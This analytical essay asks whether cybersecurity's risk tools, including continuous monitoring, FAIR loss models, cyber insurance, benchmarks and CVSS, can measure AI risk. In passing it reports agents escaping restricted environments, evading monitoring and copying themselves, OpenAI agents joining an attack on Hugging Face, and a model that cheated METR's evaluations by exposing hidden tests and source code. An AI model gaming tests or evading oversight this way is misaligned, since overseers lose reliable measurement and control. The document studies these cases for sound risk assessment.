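The main advantage in cybersecurity is a shared catalogue of known flaws. When researchers find a flaw, they can usually get it listed with a public identifier and the affected versions. A hotel, for example, can then run a scanner that compares the catalogue with its software inventory. AI developers have no equally well-established catalogue of model abilities. Someone who discovers that a certain prompt makes a model much better at hacking may post it online, tell the developer, or keep it secret, and a company that uses the model may never hear of it.

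Removing an ability from an AI model is also harder than patching a software flaw. The Log4j patch removed something that hardly anyone wanted. A model's ability to find software vulnerabilities helps defenders as well as attackers, so its developer may not want to remove it and may not be able to do so cleanly. The developer can instead restrict who uses the ability, but only while it hosts the model itself.

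### Can continuous monitoring detect an ability?

US agencies moved away from occasional security assessment well before the current AI models. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 required them to assess their security controls at least once a year. NIST went further in September 2011 with a guide to continuous monitoring, *Information Security Continuous Monitoring for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-137). The guide defines continuous monitoring as "maintaining ongoing awareness of information security, vulnerabilities, and threats" to support decisions about risk.

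"Continuous" here means often enough to support those decisions. An agency checks controls more often if they change frequently, protect an important system or have known weaknesses. For instance, it would check computer settings more often than its staff vetting procedures. If a manufacturer issues patches every month, the agency might scan for vulnerabilities at least monthly. An incident, a new threat or a significant change to a system can also prompt an unscheduled assessment.

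This is a strong reply to the objection about speed. An organisation that follows SP 800-137 does not have to wait until January to reassess a model it replaced in June. But the program collects information "in accordance with preestablished metrics", such as the number of unauthorised access attempts or unapproved devices. These metrics are counts of events and conditions that somebody has decided to look for.

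An AI agent's new ability may not show up in logs until the agent uses it. Suppose a company's agent becomes able to break out of the restricted environment where it works, perhaps because an engineer gave it a better memory. As long as its tasks are easy, it has no reason to try, so the logs look the same as they did last month even though the risk has gone up. Monitoring would reveal the escape if the company was watching the right connections, but only after the agent was out.

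An event that reveals an ability is useful only if someone understands it. OpenAI, for example, missed the significance of its agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face. NIST warns of a related problem in ordinary security work, where investigators may respond to a worrying metric by checking only a predetermined list of causes and overlook the real one.

To find an ability before anyone uses it, a developer has to draw it out by giving the model hard tasks, good tools and plenty of computing time. Security teams similarly hire testers to break into their systems. NIST's version of continuous monitoring includes repeated assessments as well as automatic alerts, so capability tests would fit within it. The tests would still have to measure what they are meant to measure, and some widely used ones are flawed.

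NIST seems to accept that its existing guidance needs work here. MeriTalk reports that the agency plans to examine how monitoring and logging should change for AI, and may update its log management guide, SP 800-92. It also plans to convene a group on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents. Better logs would help an investigator reconstruct what a model did, but they would not show what it could have done on tasks nobody gave it.

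### Triggers for reassessment

A schedule alone is a poor way to decide when to test a model again. NIST's idea of an event-driven assessment is more promising, provided that the list of events includes the ways in which a model's abilities change or become known. For an AI system, the list might look like this:

| Trigger | What to test again | Who is likely to know first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new model or version, even under an old name | All the abilities in the original assessment | The developer |
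| A new harness, tool or permission, or a larger computing budget | The model together with the new equipment | Whoever runs the system |
| A credible report that the model can do something new | Whether the organisation's own testers get the same result | Outside researchers or users |
| An incident or near-miss | Other copies of the model, and models with similar training | The operator or the victim |
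| A large increase in use | Behaviour too rare to appear in earlier tests | The developer |
| A fixed date, if nothing else has happened | The old model with the latest prompts and harnesses | Whoever set the date |

The October 2026 document on control incidents includes some of these triggers. According to The National Law Review, it advises organisations to do a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment, and to start only when their leaders are satisfied. This would cover a new model and probably a new harness, but not a discovery that an outsider makes three months after deployment.

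The right-hand column shows a problem for ordinary companies. A hospital that buys a chatbot knows when it gives the chatbot access to patient records, but it may not know when the developer has updated the model or when another customer has found a way round the safeguards. The hospital could require the developer to report both, as companies already require software suppliers to report security flaws. A large hospital group might get this requirement into its contract, but a small clinic would probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

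Too many triggers would also be self-defeating, because a busy developer who had to run a full set of tests for every new tool would either stop adding tools or, more likely, stop taking the tests seriously. A sensible compromise would be to run a short set of tests after each minor change, and the full set only when the results move by more than an agreed amount.

A developer can also rely less on knowing exactly what a model can do. The October document advises developers to assume, when designing controls, that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. NIST allowed a similar approach to highly skilled attackers in 2012, noting that an organisation unsure how likely an attack was could assume the worst case. This approach restricts many agents that would never have caused trouble, but the restrictions are already in place if an agent turns out to be more capable than its last assessment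 suggested.

The inventory and the rest of the procedure remain useful if the organisation lists each model together with its equipment and reassesses it after particular events as well as on particular dates. These steps change the framework's content and make small repairs to its method. Nobody has a comparable repair for an ability that no one has yet used or thought to test. Cybersecurity has the same problem with undiscovered flaws, but a security team can at least expect a patch soon after someone finds the flaw.

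## Whether cyber loss models can price AI harm

Security teams know they will miss some flaws, and many use loss models to estimate what those flaws will cost in dollars. A company can use these estimates to judge whether a safeguard is worth its price, and an insurer can use them to set a premium. If the same models work for AI, much of the cybersecurity method also applies. Otherwise, an assessor can still enter a likelihood for AI harm, but it may be a guess.

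### How FAIR works

The best-known model is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, a standard from an industry consortium, defines risk as the probable frequency and probable size of future loss. An analyst takes one scenario, such as criminals attacking a retailer with ransomware, and splits it into factors:

- Threat event frequency is how often someone or something acts against the asset, whether or not any harm follows. A technician tripping over a server's power cord is a threat event.
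- Vulnerability is the chance that a threat event becomes a loss, for example because the cord comes out. In FAIR the word means a probability and not, as elsewhere in security, a weakness.
- Loss event frequency is the first figure multiplied by the second.
- Primary loss is what the event costs the asset's owner directly, such as idle staff, investigators and new equipment.
- Secondary loss is what the owner loses when other people react, for example when customers sue or a regulator imposes a fine.

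Suppose that criminals attack the retailer four times a year and that each attack has a 10% chance of success:

4 × 10% = 0.4 losses a year

Suppose also that a successful attack costs $1.5 million directly, and that one in five leads to lawsuits and lost customers worth another $5 million:

$1.5 million + 20% × $5 million = $2.5 million for each loss

0.4 × $2.5 million = $1 million a year

The retailer will lose nothing in about two years out of three and at least $1.5 million in the others, so it will hardly ever lose exactly $1 million.

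Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so The Open Group tells analysts to give each one a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value. The true figure should fall inside the range 90% of the time. To check this, an analyst imagines choosing between two bets with the same prize. One pays if the true figure is in the range, and the other pays if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. If the analyst would rather spin the wheel, the range is too narrow.

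A computer then picks a value for each factor from its range, calculates the year's loss, and repeats this thousands of times (a Monte Carlo simulation). The retailer can use the results to estimate its average annual loss and its chance of losing more than, say, $10 million in a year.

### Heavy tails and shared failures

Actuaries use a similar calculation to price insurance. They use past claims to estimate how often customers will claim and how large the claims will be, multiply the two, and add a margin for costs and profit. This works well for car insurance because there are many similar claims and no single crash costs much compared with the total.

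Cyber losses are difficult to model. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) analysed 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020, but the database recorded a loss for only 4,667. Among 858 malicious data breaches with a known cost, the median loss was $0.5 million and the mean was $22.13 million. A mean this far above the median suggests a heavy tail, in which a few very large events account for most of the total. The paper also found that the frequency and size of losses changed considerably over time, and it assumes that companies kept many events secret.

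The tail of the loss distribution may be so heavy that the average is useless. According to *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), cyber losses mostly follow distributions with an infinite mean. Suppose, for example, that every loss is at least $1 million and that the chance of a loss exceeding x million dollars is 1/x. One loss in ten then exceeds $10 million, and one in a hundred exceeds $100 million. Losses ten times as large are a tenth as likely, so those between $10 million and $100 million add as much to the average as those between $1 million and $10 million. Each further tenfold range adds the same amount again, so the average is infinite.

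No company can really lose an infinite amount. The practical meaning is that one new event can overturn an average that took years to calculate. An insurer can protect itself by limiting what it will pay:

| Most the insurer will pay for one claim | Average payment for each claim |
| --- | --- |
| $10 million | $3.3 million |
| $100 million | $5.6 million |
| $1 billion | $7.9 million |
| No limit | No finite average |

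A coverage limit makes it possible to price the policy, but the insurer does not price losses above the limit, which remain with the customer.

Insurers also need their customers' losses to be reasonably independent. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and will receive more than 20 less than once every 500 years. Now suppose all 1,000 companies depend on one cloud provider, which has a 1% chance a year of failing. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion when the provider fails. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) explains that a massive cloud failure threatens the pooling of risk on which insurance depends. *A novel k-generation propagation model for cyber risk* (2024) says that claims data are also too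 scarce to support the more advanced statistical models of how losses move together.

The cyber loss models that might be applied to AI are therefore unreliable even for cyber losses. They work best when losses are frequent, limited in size and independent of one another.

### Pricing a chatbot's mistakes

Some AI harms fit that description. The FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, has published a five-step approach for generative AI. A company identifies how it is exposed, from staff who use chatbots without permission to attackers who use AI, and writes a scenario for each exposure. It then quantifies the scenarios, identifies what drives the risk, and compares possible responses. The institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* gives an example with a 5% chance in the next year that employees will leak sensitive information through a language model and cost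 the company $5 million, which is an expected loss of $250,000.

Wrong advice is another suitable case. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. Suppose that an airline's chatbot answers 200,000 questions about refunds a year and wrongly promises money in one answer out of 1,000. Suppose too that 30% of the customers who receive such a promise claim on it, that the airline pays each of them $800, and that 1% of the claims lead to a dispute costing $20,000:

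200,000 × 1/1,000 = 200 wrong promises

200 × 30% = 60 losses

60 × ($800 + 1% × $20,000) = $60,000 a year

The airline can estimate most of these numbers by reading a sample of conversations and counting claims. The chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days, but that does not matter much in a model built from probabilities. The FAIR Institute makes this point in FAIR's favour.

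The assumption of independence is a bigger concern for the airline. The Open Group states that FAIR's factors are assumed to be independent and identically distributed, but a faulty update affects every conversation at once. If an update raised the error rate to one in 20 for a month, the airline would lose about $250,000 in that month, over four times its expected loss for the year. An analyst could account for this by adding a faulty update as a separate scenario.

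Deciding what counts as a loss event is harder. In a talk summarised in the FAIR Institute's *How to Get Started with FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk*, Brandon Sloane, a risk manager at Meta, asked whether an AI system's offensive joke is a loss event for every person who sees it, and called this "an open question for the FAIR community".

FAIR also measures loss from the point of view of the "primary stakeholder", who owns the asset or is accountable for it. Harm to anyone else counts only if their reaction causes the primary stakeholder a loss. The patients whom the hospital's algorithm passed over did not know about their scores, so they did not sue. A FAIR analysis for the hospital could have correctly put its financial loss near zero while leaving out the harm to those patients.

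### Adding a trillion-dollar catastrophe

Suppose that an analyst tries to include an AI catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. One expert thinks its annual probability is 1 in a million, another thinks it is 1 in 100, and others are in between:

| Annual probability | Expected loss a year |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion |
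| 1 in 100 | $10 billion |

The expected cost of the catastrophe ranges from no more than that of the retailer's ransomware problem, at the top of the table, to 10,000 times as much at the bottom. Because the total depends almost entirely on the guess about this one probability, refining every other estimate in the company's risk register would barely change it.

Simulation over a range does not help. The Open Group advises analysts who know only the minimum and maximum to treat every value between them as equally likely. This gives an average probability of about 1 in 200 and an expected loss of $5 billion. Another analyst might reasonably treat each tenfold step as equally likely, so that a value between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 is as probable as one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The expected loss is then about $1.1 billion. The two analysts' estimates differ by nearly $4 billion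 a year, even though they use the same evidence and the same range.

Waiting for evidence would take too long. If the true annual probability were 1 in 100, the chance of 20 years without a catastrophe would still be 82%. If it were 1 in a million, the chance would be over 99.99%. Therefore, 20 such years would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. By contrast, the retailer will learn within a few years whether its ransomware estimate was badly wrong.

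Analysts can still use the calculation to find how likely a disaster must be for a safeguard to be worth its cost. The safeguard in the earlier example, which cost $100 million a year and halved the chance of a $1 trillion disaster, is worth its cost to society if that chance is above 1 in 5,000. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above 1 in 5,000. But this calculation does not give insurers the price they need.

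### Turning benchmark results into expected damage

One way to improve a bad guess is to break it into smaller guesses that people can check. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed attempt to do this for AI in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They argue that developers' capability thresholds do not measure risk, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it.

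The researchers, who included a team from SaferAI, chose nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one they estimated four factors and multiplied them:

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success = expected damage a year

This is close to FAIR. The first two factors give FAIR's threat event frequency, and the third is its vulnerability. Unlike a FAIR analyst, they counted economic damage worldwide, not just one company's losses.

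One way to estimate an attack's chance of success is to split it into necessary steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, using the standard catalogue MITRE ATT&CK. Small improvements at each step can compound. If an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance at each, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60%, that rises to about 8%.

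The researchers first used police reports, security companies' data and similar sources to estimate each factor for a world in which AI gave attackers negligible help. They then used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts questions such as how likely an attacker is to succeed at a given step when using an AI system that can do a given task. The answers link a test score to a probability, provided that the benchmarks measure what matters to a real attacker.

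The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert made about 50 estimates, with ranges, then revised them after discussion with the others. This took so long that the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios. The model played five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible figures. The researchers combined the results using a Monte Carlo simulation.

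In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. No single factor accounted for the increases across scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Expected damage rose further when the researchers assumed an AI system that could do every task in both benchmarks.

The results for the two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, are doubtful. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder the attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, and this by itself lowered the average. On the one scenario both groups assessed, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts'. No human panel assessed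 the other eight scenarios.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their risk model leaves out improvements in defence and assumes that attackers can get round an AI model's safeguards. They also concede that people are bad at estimating extreme damage intuitively, and that an entirely new kind of attack would need a different approach. These last two limits matter most here, because the trillion-dollar catastrophe is both extreme and new. The study's method is therefore promising for estimating how much worse AI makes familiar crimes, but it covers little of the harm that makes up most of the total.

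### Methods from nuclear power

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the probability of disasters that have never happened. The technique combines event trees, which follow the possible consequences of one failure, with fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to the failures that could cause it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers adapt it.

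One branch of an event tree might begin when a reactor loses its outside power supply, once in 20 years. Both emergency generators then fail to start (1 in 1,000), and the operators fail to restore power in time (1 in 10):

1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 200,000 a year

Engineers can check this without waiting 200,000 years, because they can test generators every month and keep records of power cuts. They calculate the probability of the disaster from events that are common enough to count.

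Aviation regulators also set a limit on acceptable risk. Campos and colleagues cite the US standard that a catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They want a similar risk tolerance for AI, preferably set by regulators, and they show how a developer could use one. Suppose the tolerance for a certain attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and a model with a given test score would raise the chance to 1 in 50 a year without safeguards. The safeguards would then have to stop 95% of such attacks. If the next model is more capable, its safeguards would have to stop a larger share.

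The weak point is the 1 in 50 probability. Maintenance records can show how often a generator fails, but an AI developer has no similar records of how often a terrorist decides to make a weapon or an agent decides to escape. Some of the steps also involve people or systems that adapt, which a generator does not do. Expert opinion can fill the gaps, but nuclear engineers, who also rely on it, combine it with a great deal of measurement.

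The history of nuclear power suggests that the method can be useful before its numbers are reliable. The first large US assessment, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, was heavily criticized for understating its uncertainty, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later and involved a small leak and operator mistakes. The study had ranked such events as a greater danger than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. An AI developer could likewise use an event tree to identify which step to guard, even if it did not believe the final probability.

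### What insurers have done

Insurers have to back their estimates with money, so their behaviour is a useful check on whether cyber loss models can price AI harm. Much of their exposure to AI is "silent", meaning that older policies neither explicitly include nor exclude it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that most of the risk from AI agents falls under cyber, professional and general liability policies that do not price it. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought that their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one business in five claimed to have a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

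Some insurers have started to exclude AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans at that time to use the exclusions.

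Other insurers have begun to sell AI cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's that pays for certain losses if an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. This cover is narrow and depends on a drop in performance that the insurer can measure.

An insurer may exclude AI because nobody can price the risk, or because it doesn't want to give away cover that it could sell separately, so the exclusions alone don't show that AI risk can't be priced. Cyber risk was also excluded from general policies while insurers sold separate cover for it. In 2014, US insurers received standard wording to exclude data breaches from general liability policies, and the market for separate cyber policies kept growing.

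Trout and colleagues think that AI cover could reach billions of dollars for a single company by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, so this estimate is likely to be somewhat optimistic. They suggest that insurers set prices partly from tests of how a customer's agents perform, much as cyber insurers use the results of simulated attacks. They are pessimistic about shared failures, however. Three providers supply the models for over 80% of deployments, and the report recommends that insurers exclude losses from a failure at one of these providers until they can model them. Such a policy would cover a business for its own agent's mistakes but not for a provider failure, the event most likely to affect all customers at once.

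For the worst cases, including AI-assisted weapons and loss of control, they turn from ordinary insurance to a mutual insurer jointly owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government support. Nuclear power is again the precedent. In 1957 private insurers would cover an American reactor for only $60 million. Congress added $500 million of government cover and limited the operator's liability to the combined $560 million. Nobody needed to know the probability of a meltdown to set these limits, because the law left any larger loss with the public.

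Cyber insurers also decline to cover extreme losses. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Even a policy that covered a catastrophe would only shift its cost. Ziosi and colleagues leave risk transfer out of their account of mitigation because it does not itself reduce harm.

### Which harms will produce data

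Cyber insurance also began with poor data. Companies started selling it in the late 1990s, before US states required businesses to disclose data breaches. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) cites 2019 research that found insurers often priced policies using expert judgement and a few facts, such as revenue and industry. Insurers made expensive mistakes, and when ransomware claims surged around 2020, they raised prices and started to require better login security. They may be able to learn about AI in the same way.

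Trout and colleagues doubt that insurers can simply repeat the process, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, task length would grow eightfold during a one-year policy, and claims from the first month would be a poor guide to claims in the last. This is a serious problem for an insurer that relies on old claims, but less so for one that regularly tests its customers' systems, particularly if the harm is common enough for errors to show up quickly.

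The reply from cyber insurance is therefore good for some AI harms and no help with others:

| Harm | What evidence will accumulate | Can a loss model price it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot gives customers wrong advice | Many small claims, and conversations that the company can check | Yes, if the company updates the estimate after each new model |
| An agent deletes files or makes a wrong payment | A growing number of incidents, mostly at businesses that notice them | Probably, up to a limit |
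| Criminals use AI in ordinary cyberattacks | Many claims, but little evidence of whether the attacker used AI | Yes for the attacks, less well for AI's share of them |
| A biased program passes people over | Few claims, because the victims seldom know | Only if somebody tests the program and counts harm to outsiders |
| A popular model fails at thousands of companies | Very few events | Only roughly, from imagined scenarios and with strict limits |
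| AI helps to start a pandemic, or people lose control of it | No record of the event itself before it happens | No |

Near-misses can fill in part of the last row. A developer could estimate the early steps of an event tree from the share of OpenAI's agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, and from experiments on whether agents evade monitoring or copy themselves to other computers. More near-misses would improve those estimates, but they would not show how often a small escape becomes irreversible. The expected loss depends on that number as much as on all the others.

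## Whether the risk can be measured at all

Nobody can quantify an irreversible escape, but developers publish long lists of test scores with each AI model they release. If those scores are a poor guide to risk, an organisation can go through the AI RMF's Measure function and still learn very little. Cybersecurity's measurements have serious problems too, even though the field has severity ratings and decades of incident reports.

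### Practices, performance and harm

An organisation that uses a risk framework might try to measure three things, and people often treat success at one as success at all of them:

| What to measure | A hospital's backups | A chatbot that gives medical advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a practice is in place | Does the hospital test its backups? | Does the developer test the chatbot's advice before each release? |
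| How the system performs on a test | How many files did staff restore in the last drill? | What share of 1,000 test questions did the chatbot answer safely? |
| How much harm results | How many patients suffered because records were missing? | How many people followed bad advice and became ill? |

Practices are the easiest to measure, in AI as much as in cybersecurity, because an auditor can look at records and interview staff. Measuring performance requires a good test, and measuring harm requires finding out what happened to people afterwards.

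In the AI RMF, NIST acknowledges a "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for AI risk and trustworthiness. It warns that organisations can oversimplify or game their measurements, and that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those in real use. Under MEASURE 1.1 in NIST's *Measure*, an organisation starts with its most significant risks and documents any that it will not or cannot measure. Documenting these gaps is honest, but a developer could achieve the outcome by recording that it cannot measure its model's worst danger, without anyone learning more about the harm.

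### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Its construct validity is how well it measures the property it is meant to measure. For example, a spelling test in tiny print has poor construct validity because a child with bad eyesight will fail it even if she spells well.

The "construct" is the property itself, such as reasoning or skill at hacking, which nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks. Different tests of the same construct should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than with tests of something else (discriminant validity). If models' scores on a virology test closely tracked their scores on a poetry test, the virology test might only be measuring each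 model's general ability.

Few benchmark designers are this careful. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a small lead reflects a real difference or chance. On a test with 100 questions, one of two equally good models could easily score four points higher by luck.

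Reusing convenient material causes subtler problems. Some benchmarks reuse questions from a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

The review stops at 2024, and when two experts reviewed the same article, they agreed only moderately. It covers published academic benchmarks, not the private tests that developers use to decide whether a model is dangerous. But developers also rely on public benchmarks, and one of the best known had a more basic fault.

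### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro takes past changes to real software projects and has a model write each change itself. Automatic tests that the model cannot see then check whether its code works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for an older benchmark that had become contaminated, meaning that test material had got into models' training data. Within eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

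In July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while experienced software engineers judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. Both groups looked only at flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults elsewhere.

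The faults push scores both up and down. Some tests require details that the instructions never mentioned, so they reject working code. Others check too little and accept incomplete code. Some instructions leave out requirements or point the model towards the wrong behaviour. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of them, because only 70% are sound. It is therefore hard to say whether the true score should be higher or lower.

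Faults in such evaluations matter for risk as well as for marketing, because OpenAI uses the evaluations in decisions about safety and release. Reassuringly, OpenAI found the faults by ordinary checking, which AI models made easier, and someone could write a better set of tasks.

### Scoring a model that cheats

A sound task can still produce an ambiguous score if the model cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

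METR calculated the result under three scoring rules:

| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

The model and its answers were the same in every row. The middle interval is so wide, from less than two working days to more than five working years, because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

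Which rule is best depends on what the assessor wants to know. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about agents that break out of their test environment should take a successful cheat as evidence of a relevant skill, though it does not show that the model could have done 270 hours of honest work. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, although METR reports that the review did not alter its conclusions.)

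Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in an evaluation may not carry over to ordinary use.

### What 300 clean results prove

Suppose a developer avoids all these problems. Its tasks are sound, and the model doesn't cheat and never gives a dangerous answer in 300 independent trials. The developer would like to conclude that the model is safe.

To see how much the result proves, let p be the true chance of a dangerous answer in each trial. The chance of seeing none in 300 is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

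(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p ≈ 0.01

The developer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. In a million similar uses, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 dangerous answers. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot establish that. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean trials, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

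Even this limit holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question are not independent. A criminal also keeps trying requests until one works and then reuses it, instead of choosing requests at random, so the failure rate he encounters may bear no relation to the one the developer measured.

### A trial with novices

A high benchmark score may also fail to translate into danger, because a person still has to use the answers. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Leading models had outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, and the trial tested whether they would help beginners in a real laboratory.

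Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and to the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

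The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

So few people finished that Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a later analysis. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so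 the trial isn't proof that AI doesn't help.

The study is still good evidence that benchmark scores can mislead. Experts write the questions in biology benchmarks and can spot a bad answer, but a beginner may not. The models often gave participants incorrect sequences and materials. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

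Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Models have improved since the trial, and people may have become better at using them. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it could not measure how many people would want to do such a thing. It still measured performance, although it came much closer to real harm than a benchmark does.

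### Can cybersecurity measure security?

Cybersecurity practitioners have similar complaints about their own field. The German Marshall Fund's *Quantifying Risk* credits the CSF with putting risk at the centre of how organisations think about cybersecurity, but complains that the framework did not give them the tools to measure that risk. It also claims that cybersecurity was in worse shape than ever "by any measure", which is hard to support if those tools are missing.

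Herley and van Oorschot argue in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because someone may break in tomorrow. This is the same problem as with the 300 clean trials. Nobody can refute a claim such as "you must do X to be secure" either, since that would require showing that a system without X is secure. Security teams therefore accumulate rules and have little basis for dropping any.

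Herley and van Oorschot conclude that reliable measurements of outcomes are the exception in security. Password rules are a good example. In the late 1970s, researchers recommended that passwords include capitals, digits and special characters, assuming this would make them more random. Many organisations adopted the rule, partly because of a NIST standard. For three decades hardly anyone checked whether it worked, and when researchers did, they found it did not have the predicted effect. NIST dropped the recommendation in 2017.

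Even when data exist, a simple comparison can give the wrong answer. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk*, show how a study can find that companies which spend more on security, or install more updates, suffer more attacks. One way this can happen is that attractive targets spend more. Suppose that strong security halves the chance of a breach for banks and for bakeries:

| | Strong security | Weak security |
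| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks breached | 180 of 900 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Bakeries breached | 2 of 100 (2%) | 36 of 900 (4%) |
| All companies breached | 182 of 1,000 (18.2%) | 76 of 1,000 (7.6%) |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would think that strong security more than doubled the danger. Woods and Böhme find that once researchers account for threat and exposure, security helps explain which companies attackers compromise, especially if a study uses several indicators of security. Researchers can therefore measure outcomes in cybersecurity if they take enough care. AI researchers will need the same care, since a developer that monitors its agents closely may report more incidents than a careless one.

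### The CVSS severity score

The best-known measure in cybersecurity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. A company with thousands of unpatched flaws can use it to decide which to fix first.

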